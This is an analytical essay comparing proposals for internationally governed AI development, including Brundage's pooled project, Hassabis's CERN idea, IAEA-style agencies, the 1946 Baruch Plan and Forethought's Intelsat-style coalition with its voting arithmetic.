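Suppose five companies of equal size each contribute a share *x* of their computers to the project. In units of one company's original computing power, the project then has 5*x* and each company keeps 1 − *x*. At 3%, the project has less than a sixth of what each company has kept. The two are equal when *x* is one-sixth, or about 17%. For a tenfold lead, each company would have to hand over two-thirds of its computers. Pooled talent and methods could bring the lead sooner, but the project would have the time to be careful that Brundage wants only after the companies had given up most of their ability to compete at the frontier. His plan starts as a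 pooled project and, if it succeeds, absorbs the frontier work of existing developers, though they could still make chips, smaller models and products.

Brundage acknowledges that such a project would concentrate power, so he proposes sharing decisions about the centralised AI widely. The public and governments would help write the rules for the AI's behaviour, riskier decisions would need wider approval, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them. He compares this to electricity companies, which are often monopolies under close regulation. But a government can regulate an electricity company because the government is much stronger. The project's members might lose that advantage once it had superhuman AI, so the dispersed voting rights would need some physical means of enforcement, such as control of the data centres.

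### Hassabis and the final steps

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would merge the projects only at a late stage. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if every other major company agreed to one. "I think so," he said, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. He said he had always hoped the field would collaborate as AGI came close, with the best minds taking "the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way" in an international equivalent of CERN, perhaps alongside philosophers, economists and social scientists.

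He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be useless unless the world agreed on at least minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Wright thinks the offer is easy to make because nobody expects every rival to accept.

The condition may be convenient, but it is reasonable, because a developer that stopped alone would mainly help its competitors. The timing is harder to defend, because nobody knows in advance which steps will be the final ones, and the leading company would have to join when it had the most to lose. CERN's founders took more than four years to agree on a laboratory that threatened nobody's business. If governments want Hassabis's laboratory to be ready for the last steps, they will have to negotiate the terms long before then, while each company still thinks it might fall behind.

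Hassabis gives no plan for the companies. If the best researchers left to finish AGI together, the laboratory would absorb at least the most advanced part of every developer, including his own company. He has also spoken of a CERN for AGI to coordinate safety research, a smaller idea that would leave the companies intact.

### The objection that it is a distraction

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no version of the proposal is both realistic and useful. Politicians might well fund a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, but it would do little for safety. The post would support a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies, which it says would do a great deal for safety, but considers the companies' chief executives too egotistical to accept it. It recommends that governments instead agree on red lines, meaning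 things no developer may do, and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify compliance. The argument assumes that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, and that more research would not fix this.

Chatham House raises a milder version of the worry, that technical work on models could draw attention away from regulation and public engagement, and some harms appear only once people use a system.

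The best reply is that enforcement also needs research. An inspector cannot enforce a limit on a dangerous ability without a reliable test for it, and Brundage notes that outsiders still need ways to verify a system's safety without compromising its security. A public laboratory could develop both the tests and the verification methods. Governments could also create an inspection agency and a laboratory together. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes an international agency that would inspect computing and allow only countries that accept verifiable rules to import chips. A joint laboratory would train frontier models in one facility under the agency's supervision.

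This reply supports a laboratory that studies safety and has a legal right to examine companies' models. It is a much weaker argument for a €30 billion attempt to catch up with those companies, since an inspectorate can test a frontier model without owning one. Europe may still have good economic reasons to build one, but it should judge the project on those reasons and not count it as a substitute for limits.

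### The three versions and the five questions

The European blueprint gives authority to member governments, although the founders have yet to agree on how to weight their votes or how large a supermajority to require. The technical path is open, and outsiders face no prohibitions. The strongest internal check is the governments' power to refuse a release or replace the director; the expert boards can only advise and audit. The blueprint covers expulsion in more detail than withdrawal. EU law would probably set an end date, as it does for EuroHPC, whose mandate runs to 2033.

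Brundage's project has many possible decision-makers and no settled voting rule. Its technical path sets the order of security, safety and scaling but not the type of AI, which leaves room to learn. The coalition's laws, if it passes any, would determine what outsiders may do. Brundage wants strong protection for whistleblowers, open investigation of security failures and the removal of leaders when necessary, but he doesn't say who could remove them. He also asks how the project could be wound down gracefully if it failed, but doesn't answer.

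Hassabis hopes for scientific cooperation, but his remarks don't settle who would hold authority, whether the scientists would have to follow one technical approach, or who could stop them. Those outside the project would have to accept at least minimum worldwide standards, and probably a pause. He also doesn't mention withdrawal, which would be an awkward omission because a company that left just before the last step would still have its researchers' knowledge of all the other participants' methods.

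## An international agency that owns or licenses the dangerous work

A shared laboratory would give governments their own AI developer but no power over other developers. An international agency would have that power. Some proposals would have it only inspect other people's AI projects, while others would have it license them, own the computers, or build the most advanced AI itself.

Supporters often call their proposed agency an "IAEA for AI". The name causes confusion because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear work but has no monopoly on it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise to declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors count and weigh fuel, take samples, and install cameras and seals. Governments and companies own the reactors, and several countries, including Japan and Brazil, enrich their own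 uranium under inspection. The agency owns little nuclear material besides a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises admit inspectors only to civilian sites of their choosing. If a country breaks its promises, the agency's board can report it to the United Nations Security Council, where any of those five powers can veto a penalty.

The idea of a monopoly comes from a 1946 United States proposal for an Atomic Development Authority, which would have run the dangerous stages of nuclear work in every country. Governments never created the authority, and *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes the IAEA, which followed in 1957, as much weaker.

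### Why the planners of 1946 gave up on inspection

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal chaired the group, although *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its leader. The others were executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. Historians call the result the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

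After seven weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously rejected as unworkable their first idea, under which countries would promise not to build bombs, run their own nuclear industries and accept inspectors. Much of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions as well as its equipment. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Inspectors would also have to track where scientists, and probably students, worked. Talented engineers would not want the job, and less talented ones would miss factories that worked on principles they had never heard of. Each country would also suspect its neighbours of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

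Their solution was to make the activity itself illegal, whatever its purpose. If only an international body may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, and nobody has to prove what its owner intended. The same reasoning is the best argument for international ownership in AI. If only one agency may operate more than a set number of chips, any other data centre of that size breaks the rules, whatever it is computing. By contrast, an agency that only inspects has to work out what thousands of lawful chips are doing.

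### What the Authority would own

Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, which are finding the raw materials, turning them into material that can explode, and building the weapon. The Authority would have the sole right to:

- own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines and refineries;
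- own and operate the plants that enrich uranium and the reactors that make plutonium;
- do research on atomic explosives.

Countries, companies and universities could do almost everything else under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, after some years, generate electricity. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which contains an additive that makes it unsuitable for bombs. Because the Authority would still own the fuel, its staff would have a right to enter the building, and they would offer engineering advice during inspections. To enter a suspected secret plant elsewhere, the Authority might first have to convince an international court that it had grounds.

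The Authority, rather than private enterprise, would still have generated about half of the world's nuclear electricity, because each kilowatt from a safe reactor would have required about one kilowatt from the dangerous reactors that made its fuel.

Denaturing was also a weaker safeguard than the plan needed. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a skilled country could remove the additive, and estimated that it might need two or three years to turn the fuel of one power reactor into a few bombs. The nearest equivalent in AI is training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who holds the model's weights can often undo that training in days, without building anything. An AI agency that copied the Authority's leases would therefore have to keep the weights and let licensees use the model remotely.

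The consultants expected the boundary between safe and dangerous work to move as the science advanced, and they wanted the Authority to keep reviewing it. They left open which changes the Authority could make without the consent of governments.

They also planned for the possibility that a government would seize the Authority's property. Guards could not defend a plant against the host country's army, so the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the seizure would alert the other countries, which would still have similar plants on theirs. This protects against seizure better than MAGIC's single secure site, though it leaves more sites to guard.

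### Baruch's changes and the order of steps

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American nuclear weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch kept most of the consultants' design, but he would have accepted "managerial control" of dangerous work instead of ownership, and he made punishment central to the plan.

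Baruch wanted swift and certain penalties for possessing a bomb, separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, or running a dangerous project without a licence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) says these automatic punishments went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Baruch also proposed that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape penalties for nuclear violations, though the veto would remain for other matters. He wanted to avoid delay because he thought a government that seized a plant could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

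Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that other delegates praised the speech, but that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". They had a point, since punishing a great power might have meant war, and a different voting rule would not have made other countries more willing to fight.

The plan would have come into effect in stages:

1. During the negotiations, the United States would share enough theory for other countries to understand the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this could shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.
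2. Once countries had ratified a charter, the Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, take control of them and open its own laboratories.
3. It would take over the American production plants and build others abroad.
4. Last, it would take charge of explosives research and learn how to build a bomb.

Barnard and colleagues did not say when the United States should stop making bombs. Baruch said it would stop, and dispose of the bombs it had, once the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Barnard and colleagues reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed at any stage, the United States would still have plants and trained staff at home. A Soviet reader could see that other countries would open their territory to uranium surveyors years before the Americans gave up any weapons.

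### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. According to the Soviet account, which the American ambassador relayed in a telegram from Moscow (Smith, 1946), countries would first agree to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing ones. Gromyko had an obvious motive, since only the United States had atomic weapons at the time.

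The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called Baruch's plan a device for keeping the American monopoly. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, historian David Holloway's study for the Wilson Center of the cables between Molotov and Stalin, shows that the Soviet position on inspection shifted. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose any verification at all. Stalin then publicly endorsed strict international control, and Molotov proposed permanent inspectors within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet delegates later offered to begin the ban and the controls at the same time, but they insisted that control cover every stage of production from the start.

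The Soviet Union also had reason to distrust the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which would decide when each stage was complete under the treaty terms summarised in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. On 31 December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes there, so it would have been giving up its veto to a body that its opponents controlled. OSTI's *International Control*, an American government history, says the Soviet Union gave the plan's failure to prohibit the bomb as its reason for abstaining, and that the plan was dead by early 1947.

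Better terms might not have helped. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. On the American side, Zaidi and Dafoe find that the administration had lost any hope it had by mid-1946. They conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning several causes would each have been enough. But they warn against drawing too much from one case, and they think great powers today are less starkly opposed than the two sides were then.

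AI negotiators can avoid repeating the order of steps more easily than any other part of the story. If a plan requires followers to submit to inspection first and the leader to give up its advantage last, followers will see it as a trap, however sincere the leader is. The leader could make an early concession that is hard to reverse, such as placing some of its best chips in a data centre that other members can shut down.

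### Whether AI has a uranium

The Authority depended on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. Barnard and colleagues wrote that control would be vastly harder if someone could get atomic energy from clay or iron. They also doubted that anyone could reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb six years later. That bomb needed uranium or plutonium to ignite it, so control of uranium would still have been enough.

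Advanced chips are the closest thing to uranium in AI. Belfield argues that they are easier to control, because many of the steps in making them can be done by only one to three companies in the world, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods on the main export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Zaidi and Dafoe are more pessimistic. They think governments could control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry. They point out that private companies have developed AI largely in the open and that the technology is already spread through the economy. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack also gains little from more bombs, but they see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful to an army, so a government would have a lasting reason to cheat.

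Both arguments can be right, because chips may be easy to control today but matter less each year. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in four years, and many more organisations could afford it. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb never fell that fast. Controlling AI through chips would therefore give an agency only a limited period of control, and it should plan how to use that time.

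### The AI versions

The best-known proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It makes two suggestions that readers often treat as one. The first is that the leading developers should coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much frontier AI improves each year. The second is an agency like the IAEA to oversee every project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test for safety and restrict how widely a developer deploys a model.

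The joint project would build AGI, and the agency would inspect every effort above the threshold, presumably including the joint project. The agency's power to restrict deployment goes beyond any the IAEA has and would make it a licensing body in practice, but it would not own anything. Smaller companies and open-source developers could work without licences or audits.

Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, separate the functions more carefully. They distinguish research and the spread of technology from making and enforcing rules, and describe four possible institutions:

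- A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists agree on, as the UN's climate panel does.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. It might also control inputs such as chips.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, would acquire or develop advanced AI and give poorer countries access to it.
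- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computers and models they need to study safety.

Of the bodies Ho and colleagues describe, only the Collaborative might build frontier AI, and only the Governance Organization might inspect or license it. They mention the Atomic Development Authority as a precedent for the Collaborative, because both would hold dangerous technology. The comparison is only partial, since the Authority would also have written the rules, enforced them and banned competitors. Ho and colleagues expect the Governance Organization to struggle to keep its standards up to date and to persuade countries to join. They also think the Safety Project might draw good researchers away from the companies whose models most need their attention.

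Belfield connects four institutions through access to chips. National regulators would first require companies to report large training runs, then to submit evidence that a run is safe, and eventually to wait for approval. They could also block the release of a finished model. To catch secret runs, auditors might send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips; a late answer might mean the chip was being used for an undeclared run. An International AI Agency would check that each country's regulatory system worked. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs in a partnership with companies.

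National governments would therefore license, the international agency would inspect and certify, and the partnership would build AGI. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the arrangement can start with one country and grow. But Belfield expects it to take years or decades, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the rules it builds on, the American order on reporting large training runs.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, the plan behind the article by Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, is the closest to the Authority. Its International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would hold most frontier chips, and so control them whether or not it legally owned them. It would also supervise all AI research above a compute threshold, through inspections and licences, and develop advanced AI itself. Members would use the resulting AI for approved purposes on computers that the organisation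 tracks. The organisation would use advanced AI itself for only a few purposes, such as making AI safe and strengthening defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

The planners of 1946 wanted to scatter the Authority's plants so that no single seizure would be decisive. The compute organisation would instead concentrate the chips, which would make them easier to watch but worth more to whoever seized them. To protect against this, members would have off-switches. The plan suggests, as an illustration, that about 30% of the members could use them, or six countries in a group of twenty. The facilities would be far from cities so that powerful states could destroy them if the switches failed.

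| Body | Inspects | Licenses | Owns | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Yes | No | A reserve of reactor fuel | No |
| Atomic Development Authority | Yes | Safe uses | Uranium, thorium and dangerous plants | Yes |
| OpenAI's inspection agency | Yes | In effect | No | No |
| OpenAI's joint project | No | No | Not specified | Yes |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Possibly | Possibly | No | No |
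| Frontier AI Collaborative | No | No | Perhaps its own models | Possibly |
| International AI Agency | Yes | Certifies national regulators | No | No |
| US-led partnership | No | No | Perhaps its own facilities | Yes |
| Compute organisation | Yes | Approves uses | Controls most frontier chips | Yes |

### How a licence becomes a monopoly

If anyone may apply for a license but only one applicant ever succeeds, a licensing law has the same effect as MAGIC's monopoly. Because licensing looks more open than a ban, the law can create that monopoly without anyone having to defend it in public.

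A licensing agency could end up with only one licensed developer without any favouritism. Suppose five developers apply under a strict standard and each has an independent one-in-five chance of passing. Exactly one will pass about 41% of the time, none about 33%, and two or more only about 26%. The first success then makes others less likely. The winner can train large models and collect evidence that its methods are safe, while the losers can't because they have no licence to train. The agency's staff learn what safe AI looks like from the only example they have, and may begin to write the winner's methods into the standard. Security rules also favour a single developer, since protection against foreign intelligence services probably requires a government's help, and a government may help only one company.

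Belfield's plan could reach this point by design, because the partnership is meant to absorb the remaining projects in a late phase. The allied regulators would then have a single applicant, and their own governments would be partners in it. Refusing it a licence would stop the whole alliance's work.

A single licensee might still be the right outcome if only one developer can work safely, but the agency should have to show that no other developer can. It could publish its tests before anyone applies, give reasons for each refusal, and let rejected developers appeal to a body it doesn't control. It could also require a licensee to share its safety methods, so that the next applicant starts with the same evidence. These measures wouldn't help if the agency, like MAGIC, demanded a proof of safety that nobody can supply.

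### The inspector that also builds

Barnard and colleagues wanted the same people to develop atomic energy and police it. They argued that only an agency at the front of the field would recognise a new route to a bomb, and that it would need to offer interesting work to attract staff capable of spotting one. An agency that designed its own plants could also make them easy to audit.

The United States once had a domestic agency that both owned and licensed nuclear work. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, with Lilienthal as its first chairman, and gave it ownership of the country's nuclear material and production plants. The commission later licensed private reactors while also promoting the industry. Critics argued that it could not honestly regulate an industry it was promoting, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and made a separate agency responsible for safety regulation.

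An AI agency would face a more severe version of the same conflict. If its own model failed a safety test, its leaders would have to delay their main project and admit the failure to the governments that fund it. Like MAGIC, the agency could take work from competitors by lowering the compute threshold. If the agency were the only frontier developer, no outside expert would have enough experience to contradict it.

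The consultants were right that inspectors need current knowledge, but inspectors can get it without building a frontier model. Belfield expects national AI safety institutes to test companies' models, sometimes with access to the weights, and the Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues would do research alongside the companies. Such an inspectorate would always know somewhat less than the builders. That seems a smaller risk than letting the builders inspect themselves, provided the law forces companies to open their models to inspection and the inspectorate can pay for good staff.

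### The agencies and the five questions

Baruch's plan would give authority to a UN body and allow no veto on punishments, but his speech doesn't say how the body would vote. Research would stay open. The safe uses of atomic power depended heavily on denatured fuel. Outsiders would be banned from named activities, which is easier to understand than a ban on intentions. The main check is the spread of plants among countries. The speech includes no end date and no way to withdraw.

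OpenAI's proposal doesn't say which governments would control the agency or the joint project, and it doesn't discuss withdrawal. It prescribes no technical method and would leave developers below the threshold free of the agency's oversight. Its best internal check is the separation between the project and its inspectors.

Ho and colleagues leave open whether new or existing organisations would take on the four roles, so authority could be spread across many organisations. They don't commit to a single technical path. Outsiders might face standards and limits on chips, but no ban on building AGI. The main check is the division of roles, which would presumably let a country leave one body and stay in the others.

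In Belfield's scheme, authority rests with national regulators and, in the partnership, with the United States. The international agency would check the regulators. Outsiders would lose access to advanced chips, and a country that left would probably lose its supply too, unlike one that withdraws from the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its reactors already running. The scheme depends on the largest models still needing enormous amounts of computing, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken it.

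The compute organisation would have a strong executive that a parliament could dismiss, and a large enough minority of members could force a pause. The plan controls where frontier AI is developed more than how it works. Outsiders could not do research above the threshold, which would fall as algorithms improved. The checks are the strongest of any version, if the off-switches work and members don't use them as threats. A member that left and kept its chips could expect the others to disable them, with missiles if necessary. As conditions stabilised, states would take back some of the computing power and the organisation would mostly monitor, but the plan sets no date for this.

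## A coalition company with weighted votes: Intelsat for AGI

A country that leads in AI has little reason to hand its AI industry to an agency where other countries could outvote it. Forethought's plan would let the United States keep most of the votes and give its allies a say over a short list of decisions. The plan copies Intelsat, whose members voted in proportion to their share of the satellite system. Governments set up Intelsat in two years, and its satellites covered the world five years later. The United States lost its majority in the 1970s, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company.

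### How the United States came to share its satellites

In the summer of 1960, the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that it planned to build a global satellite system. Its satellites would have orbited at medium altitude and moved across the sky, requiring expensive equipment at ground stations. According to Hadshar, officials in Washington preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler stations. The officials were competing with the Soviet Union for influence in poor countries and wanted those countries to be able to connect. AT&T had little commercial reason to serve anyone beyond the United States and Europe, because most calls ran between the two.

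President Kennedy announced a global satellite system in May 1961, in the speech that also promised a Moon landing. The next year Congress authorised the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with fifteen directors, three of whom the president appointed. In an anniversary booklet, COMSAT (1978) described its task as setting up a global system with organisations in other countries "as expeditiously as practicable".

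American negotiators kept the talks small so that they would go quickly. They avoided the United Nations, where they expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. They dealt with the Europeans as a bloc and insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. They also offered temporary terms and promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better deal the second time. The Americans cared most about early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and would accept less influence afterwards. The first governments signed on 20 August 1964, in less than half the time CERN's founders had needed.

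### How the votes worked in 1964

Every member had a quota, which set its share of the costs, the property and the votes. The negotiators estimated the quotas from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

Hadshar puts the first American quota at 60.1% and says that it could never fall below 50.5%. These figures are inconsistent. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, shrinking every other quota in proportion, which would have reduced a 60.1% share to just below half. The 60.1% is probably a copying error, since the treaty's annex, as printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the United States 61.0%. The same reduction would have left the United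 States with 50.6%, still a majority.

COMSAT cast the American votes, 61% of the total in 1964, on the committee that governed Intelsat. The committee had to try for unanimity but could otherwise decide by a majority of the votes cast, so COMSAT could win an ordinary vote alone if enough other members attended to make a quorum. Fourteen kinds of decision, including those on the type of satellite, the main budgets, large contracts and user prices, required the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's own vote by at least 12.5 points. In 1964 that meant 73.5% of all votes.

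Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5% of the votes. Combined with the United States, they had 69.5%, four points short of what a decision required. The European members had the other 30.5% and could block a decision if they stayed together, but Britain, France or Germany could each end the block by changing sides. To prevent long deadlocks, the treaty lowered the margin to 8.5 points if sixty days passed without agreement on the type of satellite for the first global network, or on early budgets, contracts or launches. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly enough votes to meet that margin, so they and the United States could then overrule all of Europe.

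Hadshar reports that the committee took most decisions unanimously. The voting rules may still have mattered, because members usually know who would win a vote when they bargain over a compromise.

COMSAT also managed Intelsat for a fee. It proposed designs and budgets, selected contractors and ran the satellites. As the largest voter, it was therefore supervising its own work. The treaty limited this conflict of interest by requiring the committee to approve every contract above $500,000, and COMSAT needed the 12.5-point margin to get its fee approved. Contracts went to the best bid. When bids were equally good, COMSAT and the committee had to try to spread the work among members in proportion to their quotas.

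### How the American share shrank

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Members began negotiating permanent terms that same year. The first agreement had set a target of January 1970 for these terms, but the negotiations took more than two years, and members agreed on a text only after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. They opened the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) for signature seven years to the day after the first agreement, and it took effect in February 1973.

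According to Hadshar, the new terms capped the United States at 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager in a transition that ended in 1979. The members created an assembly with one vote per country, alongside bodies with weighted votes. They also created a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems.

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade. None of the fifteen articles in its first agreement explicitly forbids regional systems, although Hadshar writes that the agreement disallowed them. The single global system appears only as the agreement's aim. American control of rockets was probably more important than the agreement in preserving the near-monopoly. In 1965 the US government prohibited the launch of non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States, and Europe had no suitable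 rocket of its own until Ariane in 1979. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

Competition came mostly from Intelsat's own members. Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972, and a European regional network, Eutelsat, began operating in the early 1980s. President Reagan let American companies compete with Intelsat in 1984, and engineers laid the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable in 1988. Intelsat had to cut its prices to keep customers in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination forced it to make the same cuts in poor countries, where it could have charged much more. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to pay for goodwill. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

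Advanced chips could play the same role in an AGI project that rockets played in Intelsat, but the United States does not control the chip supply alone. It depends on the Dutch company ASML for chip-making machines and on TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing. In the 1960s the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but found they lacked the technology. American allies would have a stronger threat today. Hadshar expects this to improve the terms they could get, but thinks it might also slow the talks.

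The later fall in the American share would be harder to repeat. The United States traded away influence over satellites while its lead was shrinking. If its lead in AI grows during the first years of a project, as Hadshar notes, it may be less willing to make the same trade.

### The plan for nine founders

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote Forethought's plan, which he calls Intelsat for AGI. The founding members would be the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that supply essential parts of the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill proposes that a small group of democracies first agree on their demands and then bargain with the United States together, as the Europeans did over satellites.

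The founders would put in money in proportion to their shares, and the organisation would divide its equity (ownership shares) as follows:

- The United States would hold 52%.
- The other eight founders would hold 15% between them.
- Countries in "good standing" would receive 10%, half of it divided equally among countries and half by population.
- Other governments and large companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, which would help pay for successive training runs.

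Countries would have votes in proportion to their equity, while companies would receive a share of the profits but no votes. Countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on a board of governors. This threshold could exclude New Zealand, one of the founders, which would get about 0.2% if the eight smaller founders divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies. Intelsat let small members combine their quotas to share a representative, and an AGI project could easily do the same.

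The organisation would own its models but hire one or more existing companies to build them. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Half of its computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

Members would accept the ban on training above 10^27 FLOP outside the project. A non-member would be in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to train above that threshold without permission, and had not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return, it would get its share of the profits, access to the models the organisation chose to offer, and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise to respect its sovereignty and give it a fair share of newly valuable resources. But only members would be entitled to buy the most advanced chips.

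MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include changing the threshold, so the United States could apparently change it alone, and outsiders would have to obey the new limit.

### MacAskill's reasons and doubts

MacAskill thinks most of the benefits of an international project come from giving it a monopoly on AGI and keeping the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. He concedes a majority to the United States because he expects it to dominate AI with or without a treaty. He thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member would fear losing power to the others and insist on checks.

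Forethought writes in the introduction to its series that the aim is to get most of the benefits by giving other countries influence over "only a relatively small number of decisions". The United States would run the project from day to day, which would also make it less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. The United States would share the costs with other countries, attract foreign researchers who might not help an American monopoly, and secure its supply of chips.

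The plan would speed up AI development at first. MacAskill accepts this because a project far ahead of its competitors could stop and start when it needed to. He expects AI systems to do much of the work on safety once they can do research, so he would rather have extra time after that point than before it. This trade is reasonable if the project does pause, but starting or pausing a training run is not on his list of major decisions. The allies would have a say over pauses only through a "responsible scaling policy", which sets out the precautions the project must take as its models become more capable. That policy would need two-thirds of the votes, and unless it included firm rules for stopping, the United States could decide on its own whether to use the extra time the plan is meant to provide.

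MacAskill does not currently intend to continue this line of research, and he describes the unfinished plan as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He also worries about how unusual this form of government would be. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be relatively muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make AI that does what people intend. If he is right on both points, an AGI monopoly would have fewer benefits, and better voting rules would not change that.

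In another footnote, MacAskill concedes that the arrangement underrepresents most of the world's population. He defends it as possibly the best feasible option, assuming that the project needs the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence. This is plausible, but the United States took the same position in 1964, and its allies still got a say over budgets, large contracts and the choice of technology. MacAskill's list covers the choice of company, limits on the model specification (the document that describes how a model should behave), and the release of models, but omits the budget and most technical choices.

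### Who could pass a major decision

Major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them, so together the nine would have just enough, at 67%. If any of the eight with more than about a third of a percentage point refused, the United States would need votes from outside the founding group.

This calculation assumes that every share carries a vote, but companies can buy some or all of the 23% for sale, and their shares carry no votes. If companies buy all 23% and those shares are excluded from the total, it falls from 100 to 77. The United States would then hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to pass major decisions by itself.

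Companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points for this to happen. However, because the shares go on sale in stages, the United States would also have 52 votes out of 77 on the first day, unless the treaty counts unsold shares. The project would be choosing its contractor and writing the limits on its model specification at that time. The United States would need allies only after other countries had bought more than one point.

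The reserved 10% could make the problem worse. Forethought's draft treaty promises influence to members but only a fraction of the profits to non-members, so the reserved shares may carry no votes either. The voting total could then fall to 67, and the American share would be 77.6%. The United States could pass the bar alone once companies had bought 12 of the 23 points.

| Shares that count towards the total | Total | US share | Extra votes the US needs |
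|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 23% that companies buy or nobody has bought | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | None |

A treaty could prevent this by requiring two-thirds of all equity, including shares without votes. The United States would then always need another 14.7 percentage points. If the founders were the only voters, it would need the votes of nearly all its eight partners, which might give a single small country a veto.

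MacAskill's summary of the plan contains a better protection. A major decision would need the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, or six countries out of nine, as well as two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have to persuade five other members, and any four of the others could block the decision. His draft treaty omits this requirement. It would therefore not provide the "meaningful constraints on US power" that he says the plan has for the most important decisions, at least when the count excludes non-voting shares. Amending the treaty is itself a major decision, so a US government with enough votes to make major decisions alone could also rewrite the rules.

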